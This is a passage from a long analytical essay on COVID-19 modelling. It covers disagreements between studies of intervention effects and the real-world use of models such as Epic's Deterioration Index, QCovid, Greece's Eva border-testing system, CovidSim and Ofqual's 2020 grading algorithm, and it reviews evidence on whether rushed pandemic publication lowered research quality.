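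Goldhaber-Fiebert chose the share of bad models and the direction of their bias himself, so the simulation shows only that such a mistake is possible. His evidence about the actual results is more damaging. Around 3,000 of the estimates concern vaccination policy in early 2020 or all of 2020, when almost nobody could get a vaccine. The effect should have been zero or impossible to calculate, yet 79% of these estimates came out as "harmful".

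One possible reason is that governments tighten their policies when an epidemic is getting worse. If the model's delay between a policy and its effect is too short, strict policies coincide with rising cases and seem to cause them. Bendavid and Patel used delays of two and four weeks, both of which Goldhaber-Fiebert considers too short. Two weeks is certainly too short for deaths, which come about 23 days after infection on average, but four weeks is easier to defend.

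He also points out that the models provide far fewer than 100,000 independent pieces of evidence. The nine outcomes measure only three things, and IHME bases one of these, its estimate of infections, partly on its figures for deaths, so the two are not independent. National averages may also hide effects. If half of a country's states close their schools, the data show a policy at 50% strength, even though no state has a half-strength policy.

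The paper claims to report only associations, although the STAT article uses the word "effects". It still offers a useful warning that with national data of this kind, a researcher can find a reasonable-looking regression to support almost any conclusion. A single published regression is therefore weak evidence.

The same dispute has since arisen elsewhere in social science. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends multiverse analysis but warns that it can give a false impression of finality. It cites Auspurg's 2025 criticism that a study with 3.6 billion combinations overstated the uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior.

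### Why one team found robustness and another did not

| Study | What the team varied | What every model shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Structure, delays, priors, countries | Dates of measures as the only recorded cause of changes in R | Broad ranking stable |
| Chin and colleagues | Whether R depends on measures, movement or both | Imperial's general framework | Lockdown's effect large in one model, small or inconsistent in two |
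| Müller and colleagues | Statistical treatment of errors and overlap | StopptCOVID's data and its minus-one-day delay | Most effects uncertain |
| Bendavid and Patel | Policy, outcome, period, delay, country baselines | National data, delays of two or four weeks | No consistent pattern |

One explanation for the disagreement, which the evidence supports, is that the teams varied different things. Sharma and colleagues changed many details, but none of their models included data on movement, the change that made the most difference in Chin and colleagues' analysis. Sharma and colleagues also dropped their version of Imperial's original model because it lacked transmission noise, so their finding of robustness doesn't cover the model that Chin and colleagues found fragile.

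Another explanation, which is often true, is that rankings are more stable than estimated sizes. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* compared 17 models of how a mid-sized US county might reopen. The models disagreed about the scale of the outbreak but largely agreed on which strategies were better. An error that makes every strategy look twice as bad leaves their order unchanged. But that study compared projections, which is easier than working out what past measures had done, and rankings changed in the work of Chin and colleagues, where lockdown went from the most effective measure to one with little or no benefit.

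So the difference between the teams' conclusions comes more from what they varied than from whether they looked at rankings or sizes. The two teams also disagree less about lockdown than their wording suggests. In the models that Sharma and colleagues kept, a stay-at-home order added little once other measures were in force, and in two of the three models in the other study, lockdown had little or no consistent benefit. The finding that lockdown alone produced most of the effect has the weakest support in both studies.

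The high ranking of school closures is less secure than the tests under 600 conditions might suggest, because school closures weren't among the best candidates in the German re-analysis. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the German data run to August 2021, by which time schools had adapted, and because the German states tended to act together. But a government couldn't safely assume that a ranking from spring 2020 would hold a year later.

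Pooling the published estimates doesn't get around these differences. *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19*, a 2022 review, notes that several meta-analyses each covered a different subset of studies, and attributes this to how much the methods varied.

### An error that every model shares

Robustness means that an estimate stays much the same when researchers change the model. An estimate can do that and still be wrong. We can write the estimate from model k as:

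estimateₖ = truth + b + eₖ

Here b is an error that all the models share and eₖ is the error particular to model k. The spread between models reflects only the eₖ. Averaging many models shrinks the contribution of the eₖ but leaves b unchanged.

Voluntary caution can cause such an error. Suppose that in every country, closing schools cuts R by 20% and people's own caution in the same week cuts what remains by 25%. Models given only the dates of the measures will attribute the combined 40% reduction to school closures. If researchers change the delays, the priors or the formula, the estimates might range only from 37% to 43%, about twice the true figure. Leaving out countries one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two changes coincided in every country.

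Disagreement between models is just as easy to misread. If most of the models in a set are badly wrong, the spread of their results is weak evidence of how much a good model could learn from the data. Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of models, however many they include.

One way to address the shared error is to use a design that doesn't make the underlying assumption. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three main methods to US data and got quite different effects. Methods without an explicit comparison group tended to give larger estimates, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. Difference-in-differences instead compares the change in places that acted with the change in places that didn't. If R falls to 60% of its earlier level in states with a stay-at-home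 order and to 75% in states without one, the order's own effect is a 20% reduction (0.60/0.75 = 0.80), whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 40%.

This removes only the changes common to both groups of states. If people were more frightened in the states that issued orders, perhaps because more of their neighbours were dying, the 20% still includes some of the effect of that fear.

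## Records of models used by hospitals and governments

Hospitals and governments seem to have used very few of the hundreds of models that researchers published during the pandemic. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes a MedCity News survey of 80 US hospitals in early 2021. Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning tools or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Many relied on a score from their software supplier or built their own. UC San Francisco, Duke and Dignity Health decided against using any. Erich Huang, Duke's chief officer for data quality, said that a model suited to last month's conditions might not suit next month's.

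Five systems, two of them outside medicine, left enough of a public record to trace who relied on them and what happened.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

In March 2020 Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It prepared a field hospital in an indoor running track for stable patients and needed a way to choose whom to send there. Its patient-record software, made by Epic, one of the world's largest suppliers, was already calculating a score that might help, the Epic Deterioration Index. Every 15 minutes the index combines a patient's age, vital signs, nursing assessments and blood results into a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the patient is to get worse. Epic had developed it on data from 2012 to 2016, so none of the patients in that data had COVID-19.

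KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), a digest of a report by the news site STAT, said that dozens of other hospitals were already using the score on COVID-19 patients in April, and that many were still struggling to check that it worked on the new disease. That week Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a doctor who said the model was "helping save lives". A month later Epic (2020) said that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients. At one of them, the model had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40% of the cases where a patient needed a ventilator.

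The first independent test of the index came from Michigan. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed study of the index in any group of patients, and hospitals using it with very different thresholds. It examined 392 COVID-19 admissions from March to May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died. Michigan had been calculating the score since 2018 without showing it to clinicians, so it couldn't have influenced these patients' care.

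The index had an AUC of 0.79. At the threshold the team chose for high risk, it flagged 14% of the patients (about 55). Roughly 40 of those deteriorated, typically a day after the first warning. But the index missed more than 60 of the 103 patients who deteriorated. Hospitals could safely use it to choose patients for extra attention, but not to rule out deterioration in the rest.

Michigan needed to identify low-risk patients for the field hospital. Patients who stayed below a score of 37.9 for their first 48 hours had a 90% chance of avoiding deterioration for the rest of their stay. (The paper gives the size of this group as both 14 patients and 13% of 286, which are inconsistent.) Karandeep Singh, who led the study, told Reuter that his team did not think 90% was high enough to base decisions on. The surge that might have forced the hospital to use the score this way never came, and staff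 instead used the score to help rapid response teams choose which patients to check on.

Later tests broadly support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies covering 542,983 hospital stays and also found an AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Results varied a lot between studies, and one study of 500 COVID-19 patients found an AUC of only 0.63. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) found that the index performed worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

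An AUC of 0.79 is also little evidence that a hospital needed the software. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient stays and found that NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, did better than Epic's index. At the high-risk thresholds, NEWS gave a median of eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for the index.

Epic also sells a model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. The drop in patient numbers alone would have raised the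 share to 14%, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%. The study didn't check how many alerts were correct, and even correct ones would have added to nurses' workload. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained that there were too many.

### QCovid and the shielding list

England's first list of people who should "shield", or stay at home and avoid all close contact, was based on specific illnesses. It did not account for ethnicity, deprivation or combinations of conditions, so the Chief Medical Officer commissioned QCovid, a model that estimates an adult's risk of catching COVID-19 and then dying of it or going to hospital with it.

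QCovid was tested unusually thoroughly. For *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (2020), Clift, Coupland and colleagues published their protocol first, then built the model on the records of 6.08 million adults. They tested it on 2.17 million adults at other general practices, once for the spring of 2020 and again for May and June. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk included 76% of those who died. The C index for deaths among men was 0.93, although ranking people by age alone would achieve much of that. Teams in England, Scotland and Wales later tested QCovid independently, and *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms* describes their results as very good.

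The model estimates the chance of catching the virus and dying, not the chance of dying once infected, so people who shielded in spring 2020 could look safer than they were. Clift and colleagues warned that the absolute risks would change with infection rates and distancing rules.

In February 2021 the government ran QCovid on national health records and added everyone above a risk threshold to the list. The ONS, the national statistics office, puts the number added at 1.5 million, on top of the 2.2 million already there. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors (GPs), puts it at 1.7 million in *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, and says GPs had to prioritise 820,000 of them for vaccination.

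Within about a week, women who had once had gestational diabetes, a form that occurs in pregnancy and often goes away afterwards, were getting letters advising them to shield. The only diabetes inputs in the model Clift's team published were type 1 and type 2. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's data systems, counted gestational diabetes as type 2 in its version, according to *What I know so far about QCovid, Shielding and Gestational Diabetes* (2021), a post on GP Contract, a blog for GPs. NHS Digital told Digital Health that the high rating was appropriate for many of these women because the model weighed a wide range of risk factors for each person, but it began a review (*NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield*, 2021).

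Missing data caused a second problem. If a person's record didn't include their weight, the system used a body mass index of 31, which counts as obese. If it didn't include their ethnicity, the system treated them as Black, because the risk for Black people was higher. About 430,000 people had at least one such default. NHS Digital thought it "highly unlikely" that a single default would put someone on the list. When Clift's team tested the model, they had instead filled gaps by estimating plausible values from the rest of each person's data.

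The government had good evidence for the equations but much less for the system it ran, which used different data and different methods for grouping illnesses and filling gaps. A trial run on a few thousand national records, with GPs checking the people the system flagged, would probably have caught these differences, which are not data leakage and would not have shown up in a better test of the equations.

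The defaults were deliberate, and reasonable if missing a vulnerable person is much worse than alarming a healthy one. But vaccine was scarce, so moving one person forward in the queue delayed someone else. GPs could remove people who didn't belong on the list, which limited the harm but took many hours of their time.

*QCovid algorithm*, the official transparency record from the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, names the senior official responsible and quotes from a log of hazards. One hazard is that poor coding in health records could lead the model to put the wrong people in the high-risk group. The record also states that precautions have prevented the hazards it documents from occurring. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in February 2021, unless the statement refers only to the separate QCovid calculator for clinicians.

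### Eva at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far too few tests for everyone who arrived. The government worked with researchers on a system called Eva, which selected which travellers to test each day. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues described it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Nature, 2021). Eva used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices based on the results of earlier ones. It used each traveller's country, region, age and gender, along with recent test results for similar travellers. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that Greece tested roughly 7,000 households a day, about 17% of the estimated 41,830 arriving or passing through.

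The difficulty in a problem like this is deciding how many tests to use on the groups with the highest known infection rates (exploiting) and how many to use on groups about which little is known, in case their rates are even higher (exploring).

Suppose 1,000 tests on travellers from one region have found 20 infections, a rate of 2%, and 20 tests on travellers from another region have found none. A program that only exploits would send every test to the first region. But if 10% of the second region's travellers were infected, 20 tests would still find none about one time in eight. A program that explores therefore gives the second region extra weight because its rate is uncertain, and tests more people from there. If the next 100 tests are also negative, a rate of even 4% becomes very unlikely, and the program moves most of the tests back to the first region.

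Exploring means missing some infections now, because a test on an unfamiliar group will usually find fewer than a test on a group with a known problem. Without exploring, the program could miss an outbreak indefinitely, because it would never test the people who could reveal it. Exploring also supports Eva's second purpose, which Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta describe in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* as producing reliable estimates of how common infection was among travellers.

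Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reports that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as the same number of random tests would have found. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that chose travellers to test using their home countries' epidemic statistics. Those statistics were poor predictors of which arriving travellers were infected.

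Greece did not test a random sample for comparison, so these gains are estimates. Bastani and colleagues estimated the infection rate in each group, then calculated how many infections other policies would have found among the same arrivals. The comparison with random testing needs fewer assumptions than most counterfactuals in pandemic modelling, because it depends only on how many people arrived and their infection rates. Exploration also improves these estimates by supplying data on groups that a purely exploiting program would have ignored. The rates are still uncertain for groups with few tests.

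The gain also counts infections found rather than infections prevented. Nobody tested most households, and the number of cases Eva prevented in Greece depends on what infected visitors would have done on holiday. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says Eva was modular, so its operators could add information such as vaccination status without rewriting it. It also notes that the code is public.

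### Report 9 and the CovidSim code

Imperial College's Report 9 used CovidSim, a program that simulates millions of individuals in their homes, schools and workplaces and the random spread of the virus between them. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. It also projected that isolating the sick and protecting the elderly would roughly halve the deaths but leave intensive care overwhelmed, so the report recommended suppressing the epidemic with much broader distancing.

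CovidSim contributed to the government's decision to advise people to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020, but the dates don't show how much. The report came out the same day, which has encouraged the belief that one model caused the change of policy. Ministers had already taken the decision that day, so the published report can't have prompted it, although according to the report, its results had been informing policy for weeks. The advisers also had new data and work from other modelling groups. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that the existing approach risked overwhelming the health service.

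The dispute over the code began soon afterwards. Ferguson had written the program more than 13 years earlier for influenza, and he described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code. In late April, his team released a version that other programmers had helped to clean up. Critics found that it could give different results from the same "seed", the number that fixes a simulation's random choices and should make a run repeatable. Some software engineers argued that nobody should base policy on it. Defenders replied that modellers average many runs of such a program, so small differences between runs hardly matter.

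In June, Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, reran the released code and got results very close to those in Report 9. His check counters the accusation that bugs had produced the headline figures. It did not test whether the assumptions were right, because a program can correctly calculate the consequences of bad assumptions.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues examined the assumptions in CovidSim, which has 940 input parameters. After talking to Imperial's team, they picked the 60 that seemed most critical and varied them by up to 20%. The results were especially sensitive to 19 of these, and uncertainty in those inputs could grow by up to 300% in the output. If we read that as a factor of three, a 10% uncertainty in an input could become a 30% uncertainty in the number of deaths.

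Three parameters accounted for half of the variation, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021). They were the latency period (the time before an infected person becomes infectious), how long infected people took to isolate, and how well distancing worked. The last two depend on human behaviour in circumstances that no living Briton had experienced, so better code could not have supplied their values in March 2020.

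Even when CovidSim's inputs were varied, its simulated death totals differed systematically from the recorded deaths. This suggests that the scenarios or the model's structure was also misspecified, although the study can't separate the two causes.

The study did work that Imperial's team had little time for before Report 9, but it came out 11 months after the report, too late to help. *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, from CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling works, says the study was possible only because Ferguson's team had published the code. The researchers pointed out that other models used in government briefings were not open. Imperial's model, which attracted the most criticism, was therefore one of the few that outsiders could examine in detail.

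### The 23,000 avoidable deaths

The Inquiry published its Module 2 report, on political decision-making, in November 2025. It rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 was wrong and concluded that it should have come a week earlier. It also thought that if ministers had introduced the advisory measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. In the executive summary, it wrote that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

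The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate from the actual death toll. After a complaint, the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote in a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the word "established" overstated how certain the figure was and that the summary had described the wrong scenario. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that in the model, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier.

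The second criticism matters because the summary and the model describe different scenarios. In the summary's scenario, people get no advice until 16 March, and the lockdown starts that day or soon after. In the model, they get advice on 9 March and the lockdown starts on 16 March, which adds a week of voluntary caution while infections were doubling every few days. The 23,000 figure therefore reflects the whole sequence of measures, and how much of it is due to the lockdown's date alone is unknown.

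In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the full 800-page report had said more cautiously that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. He conceded less about the scenario, because the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made it clear. He added that the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence, that the model was only an illustration, and that the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in its summaries.

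Opponents of lockdown went further, with an opinion article from UnHerd (2025) calling the 48% "simply not credible" and citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average. That average is a poor test of the 48% because it compares stricter policies with milder ones, whereas the Inquiry asked about starting the same policies sooner. When infections double every few days, starting almost any measure that works at all a week earlier makes a large difference. Still, the 48% comes from one model, and such estimates can vary greatly between models. The Inquiry's case would have been stronger if it had reported estimates from several models.

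### Ofqual's grades for cancelled exams

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled the summer exams in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to arrange for each student to get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for every student, then ranked the students in each subject. Teachers tend to predict generously, some more than others, so Ofqual wanted to make the grades comparable between schools.

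Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, its technical report, calls the method "direct centre-level performance", a centre being a school or college. In essence, it calculated the share of a school's students who should get each grade in a subject:

share = C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of students who got that grade at the school in recent years. The terms q and p correct for changes in the students' ability: q is the share expected from this year's students, given their earlier exam results, and p is the share expected from previous years' students. The fraction of students whose earlier results were available is r.

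Suppose 10% of a school's physics students usually got an A*, the top grade at A level, the exams that decide university places. Based on results in earlier exams, 12% of this year's students would be expected to get an A* (q), compared with 8% of previous students (p). Three-quarters of this year's students have earlier results on file, so the share given an A* is 10% + 0.75 × (12% − 8%), or 13%. That is about four students in a class of 30, so the top four in the teachers' ranking get an A*, whatever grades the teachers predicted.

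If the school had no A* in recent years and its intake hasn't changed, its predicted share of A*s is 0%, so even the best physics student in its history cannot get one. Ofqual had also decided that the model would not follow trends at improving schools, because it thought doing so risked unfairness. The method was too unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for them instead. This favoured private schools, which have more such classes.

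Ofqual tested the approach by using it to predict the 2019 grades. Teachers had not ranked the 2019 students, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This is data leakage, because the model received a perfect ranking that it would not have in 2020. The test could show whether the method gave each school roughly the right number of each grade, but not how many students would get the right grade.

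Ofqual heard objections well before the results. Emails that Schools Week (2021) obtained under freedom of information law include a warning that inequality would be "baked into the system", since students would depend on their school's record. But nobody outside Ofqual could try the model on real cases. In its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), Ofqual said it would publish the precise details only on results day, to stop schools from working out their students' grades beforehand.

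The A-level results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and some students lost university places. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. This raised the share of A-level entries graded A or A* to about 38%, from roughly 25% in 2019, and left universities with many more successful applicants than places.

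Teachers' grades were too high overall, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Nobody can say which of the 39% of grades that were lowered were mistakes, because the students never sat the exams. More careful statistics would not have solved this problem. Ofqual knew how well a school usually did and how its teachers ranked the students, which was enough to estimate how many should get an A but not to show that a particular student deserved a B.

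### Feedback, ownership and ways to stop

| System | Feedback from outcomes | Who was responsible | Way to stop or override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index | Within days, but few hospitals published it | Epic for the model, each hospital for its use | A hospital could switch it off |
| QCovid | Complaints within about a week; no measure of lives saved | A named official in the health department | GPs could remove individuals |
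| Eva | Test results from recent travellers | The Greek government, with the researchers | The government could return to random testing |
| Report 9 | None for scenarios that never happened | Imperial for the model, ministers for the decision | Advisers could turn to other models |
| Ofqual's model | None, because there were no exams | Ofqual | Ministers and Ofqual withdrew it after the results |

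Eva had by far the best feedback, as much because of its task as its design. A border test gives a clear result quickly, and selecting travelers for testing did not change whether they were infected. Eva also made thousands of small decisions, so a mistake affected one day's tests. Ofqual's model produced all its grades at once, and students had already lost university places by the time anyone could examine the grades.

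Clear ownership did not prevent errors. Ofqual was plainly responsible for its model, and QCovid had a named official and a hazard log. Ownership helped afterwards, because someone had to answer for the error and had the power to correct it. Reuter describes a case without clear ownership, in which Stanford Medicine's rules for deciding which staff to vaccinate first left out most of the 1,300 junior doctors who had been treating patients. The university blamed a "complex algorithm", although the rules involved no machine learning.

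Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts during the first wave. Nurses noticed the problem because the alerts interrupted them, and the hospital could turn them off without affecting anything else. Missed cases are much harder to notice. If the deterioration index misses a patient, no alarm goes off, and staff will probably attribute the decline to the disease. It took a study to find that the index missed about 60% of the patients who deteriorated.

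### What case records cannot prove

These five cases are on record because a researcher, journalist or regulator took an interest, usually after a success or a scandal, so they are not a representative sample. A hospital that tried a model for a month and quietly dropped it would leave no public record, and Reuter found that most hospitals in the survey did not tell patients when a model played a part in their care. The cases therefore can't show how often models failed in use, or whether they failed more often than the judgement they replaced.

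Records of a model's use can't show whether patients were better off. A doctor who says a model is saving lives has seen flagged patients survive, but not what would have happened to them without the model. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared 9,938 patients at one hospital in 2021 and 2022. When a high score prompted staff to act, the share of patients who needed a rapid response team or intensive care, or whose heart or breathing stopped, was 10.4 percentage points lower. This is evidence for the combined effect of the score and the staff's response at that hospital. The record contains no comparable study of patients from spring 2020.

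Using a model can distort the evidence of its accuracy. If a score flags 100 patients, 74 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent 20 of those cases, the records will show that only 54 deteriorated. The score will then look less accurate because it was useful. Michigan avoided this by hiding the score from clinicians during its study. Most hospitals that relied on the score in 2020 could not have hidden it, because their clinicians needed to see it to act on it.

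## Studies of fast publication and its effect on quality

Researchers have to compare COVID-19 research with similar work done at a normal pace to tell whether haste made the COVID-19 research worse or the pandemic only drew attention to bad practice that was already common. Several teams have done this for clinical research in general, and a review of older models allows a rougher comparison for prediction models.

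### How much faster journals worked

*Global academic response to COVID‐19* reports that in the first months of the pandemic, journals took a median of 5 days to accept papers on the disease, compared with 71.5 days for papers on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* describes a laboratory study that was accepted three days after submission and later retracted. By 24 September 2020, the website Retraction Watch listed 33 retracted COVID-19 papers.

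The rush to publish varied by field and period. In urology journals in 2021, the 32 papers on COVID-19 took a median of 3.9 months to be accepted, compared with 3.3 months for other papers, according to *Time from submission to publication in urology journals*. *Time to Publication in Medical Education Journals* found that late in the pandemic, papers on COVID-19 took an average of 157 days to publish, compared with 174 days for others. So the evidence on haste is mostly about clinical papers from the spring of 2020.

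These figures also measure how long journals took to accept papers, which can be much shorter or longer than the research took. For example, a paper accepted in a week may describe a model that took two years to build.

### Early COVID-19 papers and their controls

For *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (2021), Jung, Di Santo and colleagues collected 686 COVID-19 clinical papers that had appeared by 14 May 2020. They matched 539 of these to papers of the same design published in the same journal about a year earlier. The median time to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the earlier papers. Two reviewers scored each paper on a standard checklist for its type.

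| Type of study | Measure | COVID-19 papers | Earlier controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe a group of patients (277 pairs) | Mean score out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, which follow people over time (174 pairs) | Mean score out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, which compare people with and without a condition (32 pairs) | Mean score out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Studies of diagnostic tests (53 pairs) | Share at low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |

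(The paper gives another figure for the diagnostic studies, 4 at low risk out of all 63 on COVID-19. That can't be right if 12 of the 53 matched ones were.)

Part of the gap exists because the disease was new. One item on the case series checklist is whether the researchers followed patients for long enough. Only 57% of the COVID-19 papers met it, compared with 97% of the controls, which accounts for 0.4 of the one-point difference. For cohort studies, the same item accounts for about 30% of the difference. Nobody could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year by May 2020, but some teams could have waited a few more weeks to learn who died and who went home. The rest of the gap is harder to excuse. The COVID-19 case series also did worse on choosing patients and on establishing what had happened to them.

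Jung and colleagues report that case series and cohort studies accepted in under 13 days scored lower than slower ones. The groups compared total 756 papers, but only 450 COVID-19 papers had a known acceptance time. The matched comparison had 761 papers with known times, including controls, so the slower group probably consists largely of papers about other diseases. The same difference among COVID-19 papers alone would be fairly good evidence that speed itself mattered.

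In *Following the science?* (2021), Quinn, Burton and colleagues compared COVID-19 papers with other papers from the same months instead of the year before. They assessed clinical research published in four leading medical journals up to mid-May 2020 and rated 33% of the COVID-19 papers at low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the others. After they adjusted for study design, journal, funding and other differences, the odds of a low-risk rating were about six times as high for the other papers (95% range 2 to 18). The COVID-19 papers were much smaller, with a median of 96 participants against 815. Seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers had been retracted or seriously corrected, and none of the others had, though the COVID-19 papers had far more readers looking for mistakes.

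The COVID-19 papers also left out more of the details that reporting guidelines require. Most of that difference disappears when one compares studies of the same type. Among observational studies, the COVID-19 papers reported 69% of the required items and the others 75%, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference in risk of bias remained among these studies, at 32% against 61%.

The main evidence on the other side concerns clinical trials. In *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, Smith, DeVito and colleagues (2023) compared 818 registered COVID-19 drug trials with two sets of older ones. The paper is a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted their plan before they analysed the data.

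| Feature of the trial | COVID-19 | Random sample from 2019 | Similar illnesses, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a control group | 87% | 75% | 88% |
| Randomised | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Blinded in some way | 45% | 46% | 61% |
| Registered before it began | 68% | 74% | 67% |

The COVID-19 trials look better than the random sample and slightly worse than trials of similar illnesses. After adjustment, their odds of having a control group were 1.86 times those of the random sample and 0.45 times those of trials of similar illnesses. Smith and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They also criticise Jung's team for not adjusting for other differences between its two groups of papers, such as how early in a drug's development a trial took place.

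That objection applies less to Quinn and colleagues, who adjusted for several differences. A registration also records what researchers planned, and a rushed team might depart from its plan. But the two kinds of evidence may be compatible, because haste may do more damage where nobody has to approve the design beforehand. A trial needs an ethics committee's approval, and its basic rules have been settled for decades, while anyone with access to hospital records can write up a case series. Quinn and colleagues rated only one of six COVID-19 trials at low risk of bias, which counts against this explanation, but six is very few. Most prediction models come from existing records, so in this respect they resemble case series more than trials.

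### Prediction models from before the pandemic

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, reviewed medical machine learning models published in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. They screened a random tenth of the 24,814 papers their search found and kept 152 studies. Using PROBAST, the tool that the COVID-19 reviewers used, they rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%. In the final BMJ review, 90% of the COVID-19 models were rated at high risk.

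Similar faults had appeared in older models, of which 56% had too few patients with the outcome for the number of predictors and 41% handled missing data badly.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Andaur Navarro and colleagues excluded models that used only regression and models that analyzed images, which were a large part of the COVID-19 literature. They assessed one recommended model per paper, whereas the BMJ review counted each model, so one bad paper with ten models could count ten times. The final BMJ figure covers only prognosis, while 38% of the older studies were about diagnosis, where 97% of new models were at high risk, compared with 82% of new prognostic models. The closest match is therefore 82% before the pandemic and 90% during it. Haste or stricter reviewers could explain a difference of that size.

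A narrower comparison looks worse for the pandemic models, but this may be because many of them were diagnostic. Andaur Navarro and colleagues note that an earlier version of the BMJ review had rated all 57 COVID-19 studies that used machine learning at high risk. If each study had the older 88% chance of that rating, all 57 would receive it less than once in a thousand times. At the older rate of 97% for diagnostic models, this would happen about 15% of the time.

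So haste may have made prediction models somewhat worse, but reviewers would probably have rated most of them poorly in any year. This may also explain why the pandemic seems to have hurt clinical research in leading journals more than it hurt prediction modelling. Nearly three-quarters of ordinary papers in those journals were sound, so their quality had further to fall.

### What peer review changed

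During the pandemic, many researchers posted preprints before peer review. If review corrected important problems, the published papers should differ from the preprints. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 preprints from 2021, of which journals had published 119 by the time of the study. In 65 of those 119 (55%), the published version differed from the preprint in its outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

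This is mildly reassuring about preprints, but the 33 that no journal had published may include the worst, and they have no published version to compare. A conclusion that stayed the same after review could also still be wrong, because the reviewers may have missed the same problems as the authors. For example, a reviewer who reads only the text would rarely catch data leakage. These preprints also reported randomised trials, which are usually simpler to analyse than prediction models.

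Preprints allow mistakes to be found quickly. In early 2020 a preprint suggested that the new virus contained parts of HIV. Its authors withdrew it within three days, after errors were found in their analysis. By contrast, a journal published a flawed study of face masks on 6 April 2020 and retracted it eight weeks later. These are only two cases, and the quick withdrawal didn't undo the harm. *Health and science-related disinformation on COVID-19*, a study of hoaxes in Spain, describes the HIV claim as one of the most discussed on social networks at the time. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) points out that the public, the press and policymakers were paying wide attention to biomedical preprints for the first time.

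### The Surgisphere affair

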